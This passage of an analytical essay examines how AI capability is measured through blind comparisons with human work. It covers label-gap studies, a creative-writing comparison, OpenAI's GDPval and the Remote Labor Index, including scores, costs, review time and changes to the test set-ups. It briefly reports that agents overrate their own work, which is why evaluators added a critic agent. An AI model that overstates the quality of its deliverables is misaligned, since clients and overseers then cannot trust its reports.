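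Studies also disagree about whether people treat unlabelled work as human. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that an AI label lowered the value of short-form content while a human label did not raise it, as if people had already assumed a human made it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found the opposite for music. Average liking was 2.89 with no label and 2.87 with an AI label, but 3.15 with a label saying the music came from a soundtrack.

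A blind test can therefore understate what people would pay if they were sure a human had made the work. It can still compare two works fairly if people suspect both equally of being made by AI. That was true in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, where buyers who saw no labels put the chance that a human had designed the game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the humans' games.

In creative writing, the result of a blind comparison can depend on who is reading. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. Three AI models from 2024 received the same instructions. The researchers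 also fine-tuned (further trained) one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The same 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, though never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they thought the AI's excerpt was better written. The figures for instructions alone are converted from the study's odds ratios.

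| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

An AI given only instructions passes if the buyer is a general reader but fails if the buyer is someone like an editor at a literary publisher. Most novels have to satisfy an editor before readers can buy them, but self-published authors can sell directly to readers. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and by humans, and 54% preferred the AI's.

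The trained writers may not have been fully blind. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts written from instructions alone, and the more strongly it flagged an excerpt, the less the writers liked it. Bad prose may explain part of this link, but clichés accounted for only about 16% of it. Some writers may have recognised an AI's style and marked it down, in which case the comparison would include part of the label gap. After the AI was fine-tuned, the detector flagged only 3% of its excerpts, and the writers came to prefer them to the human ones.

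None of this tests whether an AI can keep a plot going for two hours. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words costs a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for one of their writers. But they say people would still have to steer and edit the AI's text to make a publishable book.

Researchers can also inflate the quality gap by entering the best of several AI stories. Suppose an AI and a human are equally good, and someone enters the best of ten AI stories against a single human story. If the judges share that person's taste, the AI wins ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven stories is equally likely to be the best. This selection doesn't inflate the label gap, since a label experiment shows everyone the same text. The fine-tuning comparison avoided the problem by generating one excerpt per author.

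### Prejudice or a preference for human work

People disagree about whether the label gap is a prejudice that a fair test should remove or a reasonable preference for human effort and originality.

One reason to call this bias prejudice is that the AI label changes people's judgements of qualities it cannot affect. Abel and Johnson's readers found the same story more predictable when they thought ChatGPT had written it. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 people, in which the same artwork seemed less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labelled as AI-made. The paper attributes this to a feeling of threat and a belief that creativity is uniquely human.

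The penalty also doesn't shrink much when a human does part of the work. Raj and colleagues found that a story lost as much appeal when they said a person had written it with an AI model as when they said the AI had written it alone. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the bias persisted when the AI only assisted a human artist. If people were simply rewarding human effort, work made partly by a person should lose less appeal. A defender of that explanation could reply that readers don't know how much the person contributed and assume it was very little.

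However, buyers often care how a product was made. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), research on the penalty has found that people value the effort behind a work, a real connection with its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind. Abel and Johnson compare this to handmade goods, which cost more than machine-made ones that work just as well. Few people would say that someone who pays extra for a hand-knitted jumper has misjudged its quality.

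Buyers may also prefer human work for its originality. A model fine-tuned on one novelist's books can produce pages that readers enjoy, but a reader may still prefer to pay the novelist whose style it copied. In Abel and Johnson's study, 64% of the people who said they would pay more for human writing mentioned concern for writers' incomes. But when Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers that the human designer would receive whatever they offered, this made no detectable difference to the offers.

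Both views are probably partly right, but we don't have to choose between them to test capability. Even a wholly reasonable preference for human work is a fact about the buyer, and an AI's writing doesn't get worse because a reader would rather support a human novelist.

The clause "if a human had made it" works badly for memoirs, as it does for surveyors' reports. People pay for a memoir partly because somebody lived through the events in it. Cotra's forecast avoids this problem because it concerns a visual novel, which is fiction.

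## GDPval: experts choosing between AI and human work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses blind comparison to evaluate office work such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. Experts from each occupation judge the work but don't buy it.

### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, ranging from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). In each sector they selected the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Retail trade supplied only four, so the total is 44. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

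The researchers decided which occupations were digital using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They had the AI model GPT-4o label every task as manual or digital, and gave more weight to tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified, at 64%, because GPT-4o labeled explaining fees and answering the telephone as digital, though it labeled greeting customers as manual.

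Registered nurses got 81%, but an AI that writes excellent care plans could win every nursing comparison in GDPval without being able to change a dressing. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten know-how or talking to other people.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) calls it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, since AI affects some fields far more than others. Its rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and tests subjects such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but for a purchase test, a mechanical rule has the advantage of giving OpenAI less room to pick occupations in which its models already did well.

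GDPval is connected to GDP only through its choice of occupations. Each of the 44 occupations contributes 30 tasks to the full set of 1,320, and five to the 220 that OpenAI has made public. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as software developers, who earn $239 billion. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 80% of the work by value, even within these occupations.

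### Tasks with prices but no buyers

OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Those it hired had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They wrote requests based on work they had done in their careers, attached any files the job needed, and supplied the reference deliverable.

Brand and Burnham (2026) describe some of the results in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

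An OpenAI model screened each submission for obvious problems, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes. At least three people then reviewed the task, including someone from the same occupation who checked that a colleague could do it with the materials provided. The writer revised the task after each round, and the average task went through five human reviews. The experts who later judged the deliverables rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work.

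According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some of the deliverables are actual pieces of work and others are constructed to resemble them, so not all of them are things somebody paid for.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave every task a dollar value by multiplying the hours its writer said it required by the median hourly wage in that occupation. In their cost analysis, the public tasks average 404 minutes and $361, or about $54 an hour. Individual values range from $12.59 to $4,114.

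These prices approximate what an employer pays in wages, and no buyer set them. A law firm's client, for example, also pays for the firm's offices, insurance and profit. Patwardhan and colleagues say the wage figures probably understate the market cost of people as experienced as the experts they recruited. The hours are also uncertain. Reviewers checked them, but the average for the same public tasks is 9.5 hours in the paper's summary statistics and 6.7 hours in its cost analysis.

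The dollar values don't affect the main score, so a win on the $12.59 task counts as much as a win on the $4,114 one.

### The scores so far

Official scores come from the 220 public tasks. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the judges explained their choices in writing. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has not said how many judges it used for later models.

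| Reported | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13.7% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 71% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 84.9% |

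The figure for GPT-4o, which was about 15 months old at the time, comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The February figures come from Brand and Burnham, and the April ones from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). With only 220 tasks, a difference of two or three points between models could be chance. OpenAI charges six times as much for GPT-5.5 Pro as for the standard GPT-5.5, but Pro scored slightly lower, at 82.3%.

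The April scores appear to be the newest official ones. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still uses the benchmark in its research. Its paper *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, compares gains on GDPval with growth in business use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a modest correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 since April, so the best models would probably now score above 84.9%.

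On a win-or-tie scale, an AI that equals a human expert scores above 50%, because ties count for both sides. If two equally good professionals compete and the judges call 14% of the comparisons ties, each wins 43% and has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore somewhat further from equality in September 2025 than its rate of 47.6% suggests. GPT-5.2 Pro had clearly passed that point by February, with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses.

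The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, so it trails GPT-5.2 Pro by ten points on wins alone but by three when ties are added to wins.

In the original study, the models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to the human experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

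### What else could have raised the scores

A rise from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months is very fast, and some of it may have come from things other than better professional work, such as hindsight. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the AI can search the web while doing them. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of tasks now cover a period that was still in the future, or had only just begun, on the date when the task is set. One of these is an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An AI that attempts it in 2026 can look up what happened, while the expert who wrote the human version could not.

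The effect on the total can't be large, though. Five per cent of the 220 tasks is 11. Even if AI had lost every comparison on those tasks in 2025 and won every one by April 2026, that would account for only five points of the score's 37-point rise. Brand and Burnham also found two tasks with broken links, which makes them harder. Both problems will grow if OpenAI keeps using the same tasks.

Presentation probably accounts for more. GPT-5 left black squares in over half of the PDFs it made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it general instructions to turn each page into an image and check it before submitting. They also gave it better access to the web and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with such errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by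 five percentage points. Separately, letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised the win rate by as much as 6.1 points.

A client would complain about black squares, so removing them is an improvement, but it is an easy one and doesn't show that the model has become better at law or accounting. The best-of-four step is also a form of selection, although an AI did the selecting rather than a person.

Developers can also train for this kind of task. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that further training improved an experimental version of GPT-5 on GDPval. The prompts and files for all 220 scored tasks have been public since September 2025, and any developer can write more like them. Models that improve this way produce better reports and spreadsheets from a complete brief, but they may improve less at office work that differs from these tasks.

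### GDPval-AA: an AI judge and no human version

Some of the scores quoted for recent models come from GDPval-AA, a separate test that Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, runs on GDPval's public tasks. As Brand and Burnham described it in February 2026, every model works in the same scaffold, and Gemini 3 Pro compares the models' deliverables two at a time, without using the human experts' versions.

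The results are Elo scores, a kind of rating best known from chess. Under the usual formula, a model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

GDPval-AA ratings only compare models with each other. They would look the same whether every model produced work that no employer would accept or every model outperformed the human experts. GDPval-AA therefore can't serve as a purchase test by itself, and converting its ratings into a win-or-tie rate against humans would require further data.

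GDPval-AA is still useful for comparing models from different companies. For the original official scores, OpenAI ran its own models with a set of tools it had installed and ran Claude through Anthropic's website, so differences in software could affect the result. GDPval-AA removes that difference by running every model in the same scaffold, though the scaffold may suit some models better. In February it placed Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2. Brand and Burnham inferred that Opus 4.6 might beat the official record of 74% if OpenAI tested it, which is a reasonable guess if human experts share Gemini's preferences.

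In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest setting, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took 60 each. Fewer turns may make the work faster or cheaper, but a buyer can't judge its quality from the number of turns.

### What checking does to the savings

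When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, counting only the time and fees for running the model. The paper's figures for GPT-5 are 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, or about 4.5 minutes and 76 cents per task.

Nobody who cares about the result can use it that quickly, because someone has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimated the time for an expert who tries the AI once, reviews what it made, and does the whole job alone if the result isn't good enough:

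expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the AI takes, R is the time the expert spends on the review, H is the time the expert would need without AI, and w is the chance that the AI's deliverable is good enough, for which the researchers used its win rate. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. The average review took 109 minutes and the average task took an expert 404 minutes, so the calculation is:

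4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours, a speed-up of 1.12 (404 minutes divided by 360). By the same calculation, the expected cost falls from $361 to $307, a factor of 1.18.

The expert breaks even when w equals (M + R) / H, or about 28%. Below that, trying the AI wastes time. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have made experts slower than working alone, with a speed-up factor of 0.87.

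Better models shorten the job, but review time limits the speed-up. If w were 84.9%, GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, and the other times stayed the same, the speed-up would be about 2.3. If w were 100%, the expert would never have to redo anything, but the job would still take 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it review. The speed-up over 404 minutes would be about 3.6. If the review also took only 30 minutes, the speed-up would be almost 12.

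An expert who knew that the AI always produced good work would presumably check it less carefully, so 3.6 is the limit only if experts keep reviewing as thoroughly as GDPval's judges did. The formula also ignores the time offices spend checking human work. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes on every human deliverable, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 1.2 and the limit about 4.5.

It is unclear whether the 39% includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of comparisons in which the judge rated the AI's deliverable better, which would mean that experts redo the AI's work even when it is as good as their own. However, the 12.5% they use for GPT-4o is close to the 13.7% that BusinessGhana gives for the model's wins and ties combined, so the figures in the cost analysis may count ties as successes.

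The researchers also considered an expert who asks the AI again after each failure. With unlimited attempts, the expected time becomes (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, and the speed-up rises to 1.39. This assumes that each new attempt has the same 39% chance of success as the first, but a model that fails a task once may keep failing it. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, an expert who allowed it two attempts before doing the task themselves would take 429 minutes on average, which is longer than working without it. Under the paper's assumption, the same expert would take 333 minutes.

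Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate errs in the other direction. They expect later attempts to go better because the expert corrects the instructions, and later reviews to go faster because the expert knows what to look for. Which effect is larger depends on why the AI failed. The expert can easily ask for a missing section, but a model that has misunderstood a tax rule may well misunderstand it again.

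### When the brief is shorter

The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the request. GDPval's task writers specified what they wanted in detail, and several reviewers helped them make it clearer. An expert who spent more than about 44 minutes writing a request like that for GPT-5 would lose all the time the AI saved.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on less complete briefs by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts judged the deliverables as before. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the results are not directly comparable with the main scores.

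This probably overstates GPT-5's disadvantage compared with a human newcomer. The person who wrote the task also supplied the human deliverable and knew everything the short prompt left out. A freelancer who received the same few lines would make some wrong guesses too. But a freelancer could ask which spreadsheet to use, while in GDPval the AI receives one message and submits one set of files.

Clients also pay for someone to work out the missing details. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding whether to write a legal brief. GDPval's tasks start after that decision. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would suggest that people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, while their occupations remain far from fully automated.

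### Preferred, usable and bought

A deliverable that loses a comparison may still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and asked other experts from the same occupations to rate its work. These experts rated about 48% of the deliverables acceptable but not as good as the human's. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original judge and thought GPT-5's version was better. They rated about 26% bad and unfit for use, and about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

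Experts considered about 71% of GPT-5's losing deliverables at least acceptable. If GPT-5 won or tied 39% of the time and lost 61%, those acceptable losses make up about 43% of all its deliverables. Adding them to the wins and ties suggests that about 82% may have been usable, more than twice the share that matched or beat the human's. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every winning or tied deliverable was usable and that the losing ones the experts rated were typical.

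The same ratings imply that about 1.8% of all GPT-5 deliverables, or one in 55, were catastrophic. A company that used them all without checking would save roughly $360 per task in wages. If catastrophic errors cost about $20,000 each on average, they would cancel out the saving. Some would cost far less, but a wrong diagnosis could cost far more. The researchers acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

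Winning deliverables can also contain serious errors. In the medical equipment task, an AI might produce a clearer and better-looking quote than the human's but apply a discount the manufacturer doesn't offer. A judge who missed the mistake would prefer the AI's quote, and so would the customer, who would pay less, but the manufacturer that commissioned the quote would lose money.

It is hard to say how common this is. The researchers sorted the judges' written explanations by type of failure and found factual errors in only 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables and 3.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Judges complained more often about missing content and broken formatting (5.4% and 5.1% for GPT-5). But these numbers include only the errors that judges noticed and thought worth mentioning, and even experts can miss hidden errors in credence goods. Finding a wrong figure in a financial model may require rebuilding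 part of it, whereas a misplaced heading is visible at once. Judges spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task that takes nearly seven hours to do, so they could not have repeated all of the work.

The human version may also be easy to beat. The AI has to match only one person's work on each task, and Patwardhan and colleagues' cost estimates don't account for the possibility that this work wasn't good enough either. Clients often have more choice. If an AI and three professionals are equally good and a company looks at one sample from each, it will prefer the AI's sample only a quarter of the time, although the AI would win half of its comparisons against any one of the three.

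A client may gladly buy AI work that lost to the human's if it is cheap enough. But a $5 sale wouldn't pass the purchase test unless the client would also have paid a human $361 for the same pages.

Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how GDPval's judges compared the work. The judges may have thought like customers with money at stake, or they may have relied on superficial features. It would help to show judges the AI's deliverable by itself and ask whether they would accept it at the going rate. The ratings of GPT-5's failures come closest to this, but they cover only one model from 2025 and only the work that lost the comparison. Without similar ratings for GPT-5.5, its 84.9% can't be converted into a share of jobs that a client would pay for.

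## The Remote Labor Index: judging work as a client would

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare two deliverables, as GDPval's experts did, and also decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published the index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid freelancers to do.

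### Where the projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues posted jobs on the freelance site Upwork, asking for samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and collected 550 projects from them for an average of $41 each. They rejected more than half, for instance because the work depended on talking to someone or came in a file format they could not display. About 200 of the final 240 projects came from these freelancers. Most of the others are digital work that the researchers found elsewhere online and used with the makers' permission.

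Each project has a brief, the input files and the human deliverable. The professional who did the work usually reported how long it took and what it cost. The average project took 28.9 hours, three or four times as long as the average GDPval task, and cost $632.60. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects were very large, with the most expensive costing $22,500.

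Ten of the projects are public, and Brand and Burnham describe several. In one, a freelancer spent a reported 60 hours working from photographs to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features. In another, a musician took 30 hours to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

These prices are closer to real purchase prices than GDPval's wage estimates are. But the freelancers reported them from memory or records, and some are only estimates of a fair price for redoing the work. They are also low, with averages that imply about $22 an hour, compared with $54 for GDPval's public tasks, so an AI may look cheap compared with an American office worker but not with these freelancers.

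The human deliverables may also be better than a typical freelancer's work. People asked for a sample of their work tend to pick something they are proud of, and these freelancers had an average of 89 previous jobs to choose from.

### What the researchers left out

Upwork divides its work into 64 categories, and the index covers 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team, such as project management. They left out search-engine optimisation because nobody can tell right away whether it has worked. They also left out most legal work because the files contain personal information.

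Evaluators view everything in a web browser, so the researchers also excluded desktop apps, mobile apps and back-end code, the part of a website that visitors never see. Brand and Burnham think the browser requirement is why the index leans so heavily towards multimedia. Most of the remaining work is visual or audio, such as video, 3D models, graphic design, music and architectural drawings, with some data analysis, translation and contract law.

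Mazeika and colleagues also dropped content writing and related categories, for a reason unrelated to what a browser can show. AI could already do many of these projects, so they would provide little information. The exclusion is sensible in a benchmark meant to track progress, but it makes the score lower than the share of freelance work that AI can do. If writing made up a fifth of the market and AI could do half of that writing, for example, including it would have raised the best score in October 2025 from 2.5% to 12%.

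Leaving out back-end code probably lowers the score as well, since programming is one of the things AI does best, while leaving out client contact probably raises it. Nobody can know the net effect without testing the missing categories, so the score applies only to the kinds of project in the index, not to remote work as a whole.

### Two questions in one judgement

Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the human's and give it one of three ratings:

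1. It satisfies the brief less well than the human version, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the human version.

Three people rate each deliverable, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics and modeled the process on how academics review papers and grant applications. Evaluators read the brief, study the human version, and then look through the AI's files for serious faults until they are confident of a verdict, which they justify in writing. They are told to think as a reasonable client would, so that their personal tastes matter less.

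Judging work this way is also quick, because an evaluator who finds a fault that makes the work unusable can stop there. The average evaluation took 11.4 minutes, while GDPval's experts spent 109 minutes on much smaller jobs. Eleven minutes is enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but not to check a week's work that looks right. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer as AI improved. At launch, they had few enough successes to recheck every one. They also re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

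A rating of 2 requires a deliverable to be both as good as the human version and acceptable to a client. Work that meets the first requirement normally meets the second, because a client accepted the human version. But work can be acceptable without being as good as the human's. For example, a client might happily use a logo that is slightly duller than the freelancer's. None of the three ratings fits that logo, so one evaluator could give it a 1 because it is worse, and another could give it a 2 because the client would take it.

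The size of this middle group could matter a lot. On GDPval, when experts preferred the human's work to GPT-5's, they still called GPT-5's acceptable nearly half the time. If the index's evaluators fail work like that, the score measures how often AI matches the human and understates how often a client would pay.

The training materials partly steer evaluators towards judging whether the AI's work is acceptable. They describe a "zone of acceptable error" around the human version, so an AI doesn't lose marks for a small flaw or omission that the freelancer's work also has. But evaluators see the freelancer's version beside the AI's, while a client who commissions a logo from one person sees only that person's logo.

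Evaluators also know which version the AI made, and their training covers common faults in AI work, such as nonsensical lettering in pictures. This departs from the clause "if humans had made it", and the label experiments suggest that it could lead evaluators to reject the AI's work in some close cases. It can't explain most of the failures, since problems such as an empty file would make the work useless whoever made it.

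### Counting projects and counting dollars

The index's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable gets a 2 or a 3. A second measure, dollars earned, adds up what the human versions of those projects cost. The total available is $143,991. These were the results at launch:

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
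|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Manus, an AI agent sold as a finished product, ranked first in both projects completed and dollars earned, but its share of the dollars was half its share of the projects. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more.

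With so few successes, the dollars an agent earned depend mostly on which projects it happened to complete, so low earnings don't show that the agents could do only small, cheap jobs. Manus's six projects were worth $287 each on average, which is well below the overall average of $632.60 but above the median of $200. A few very expensive projects raise the overall average, and an agent that completes only six of 240 projects will probably miss them. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

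Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of getting all the projects done if each goes to whoever can do it most cheaply:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost for each project) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose humans charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI completes only the $200 one, at a cost of $3. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $803, so autoflation is 19.7%. The measure pools all the agents tested, so it rises whenever any of them completes a project that previously needed a human. At launch, autoflation was at least a little over 1%, based on Manus's projects alone, and it can't have been above 5% even if no two agents completed the same project.

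The index also gives the agents Elo ratings, which distinguish between them even when a client would reject nearly all of their work. Evaluators see two AI deliverables and say which is closer to being acceptable. The human versions have a fixed rating of 1,000. At launch, Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, a gap that corresponds to Manus winning about 64% of their comparisons.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

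In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had an automation rate of 15.8%, more than six times the best score at launch. The table shows how the scores rose and the conditions changed. The July figures and those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also appear on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

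| Model | Projects completed | Automation rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | One hour, command line |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | Its own product |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% | Longer limit, more software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 24 hours, $50, critic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 24 hours, $50, critic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 24 hours, $150, critic |

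The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Scale Labs says it scores only the 230 private projects, but its percentages give whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1% in Clark's (2026) *Import AI 464* and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. Anthropic suspended the model in June and restored it on 1 July. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes, so if 15.8% is the result of the completed run, Fable 5 succeeded on three of the remaining 22 projects.

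Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but if the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, the standard error for 38 successes is √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or about 2.4 percentage points. That gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 20%. The equivalent range for Manus at launch is about 1% to 5%, so chance can't explain the rise. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is also probably real, but the five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

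These ranges account only for luck in which projects the researchers collected, not for evaluators' mistakes or the categories left out. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since July, so the best AI could probably now score above 15.8%.

### Better models or better conditions

The first tests may have held the models back. Brand and Burnham point out that most models had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. They also worked in Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use free alternatives. When they needed a video, the command-line set-up steered them towards one video generator, which was bad at rendering text.

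By July, the Center for AI Safety had changed nearly everything about the set-up. It ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, and let them use a mouse and keyboard to control a desktop with more than 30 applications for design, video, audio and 3D work. A model could spend up to 24 hours on a project and use a powerful graphics processor when it needed one.

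The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a second AI agent, because agents are too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the finished files, compares them with the brief and sends them back with criticisms. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center found that the critic improved the results, but it does not say by how much.

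Nobody has published results for an old model in the new set-up, so it is impossible to tell how much of the whole rise came from better models and how much from the new conditions. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a partial answer. Both ran in Claude Code, with the same critic and time limit, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects. The main difference in their conditions was the budget, $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text, and the researchers set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish within them, so most of the 18 extra projects probably reflect a better model.

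The other 14 projects of the rise, from Manus's six to Opus 4.8's 20, came from better models and better conditions together. Extra time and software seem to have done little by themselves. Opus 4.5 was a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a longer time limit and more programs, but it completed only four more projects. The critic may have contributed more, or it may help only a model good enough to act on its complaints.

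It makes sense for a purchase test to count the critic's contribution. The critic is software that works on any project, much like the generic scaffold Cotra allows, and a client who receives a good video has no reason to mind that one AI agent critiqued another's work on it. But cost does matter, and the new limits are 20 to 60 times the average of $2.34 it cost to generate an AI deliverable at launch.

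Autoflation includes what an AI spends on its successes but not on its failures, and a client has to pay for both. Someone who tries Fable 5 first, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, saves money only if each attempt costs less than 15.8% of the freelancer's price. That is about $32 for the median project and $100 for the average one, not counting time spent checking the result. If an attempt used the full $150, the client would lose money on both. The average attempt presumably costs less, since $150 is a ceiling.

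### What rejected work looks like

At launch, many rejections were for faults that any client would spot. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments from roughly 400 evaluations and found that 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete, 45.6% were of poor quality and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some had several faults. One agent's house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. Other agents drew childish pictures out of basic shapes, or made web games that worked but looked amateurish.

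The early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple code. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and built interactive charts. Evaluators accepted two Halloween advertisements that Manus made for a food company's Facebook page.

The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's later attempts beside the human versions, and says a client would accept none of the three. They fail in less obvious ways than the work from 2025.

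In one project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants the same ring with a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The client needs a 3D model and realistic pictures of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looks far better than anything earlier models made. But a jeweller would notice that the prongs holding the stone are crudely rounded, even if a casual viewer might not. The Center for AI Safety calls this rounding unprofessional.

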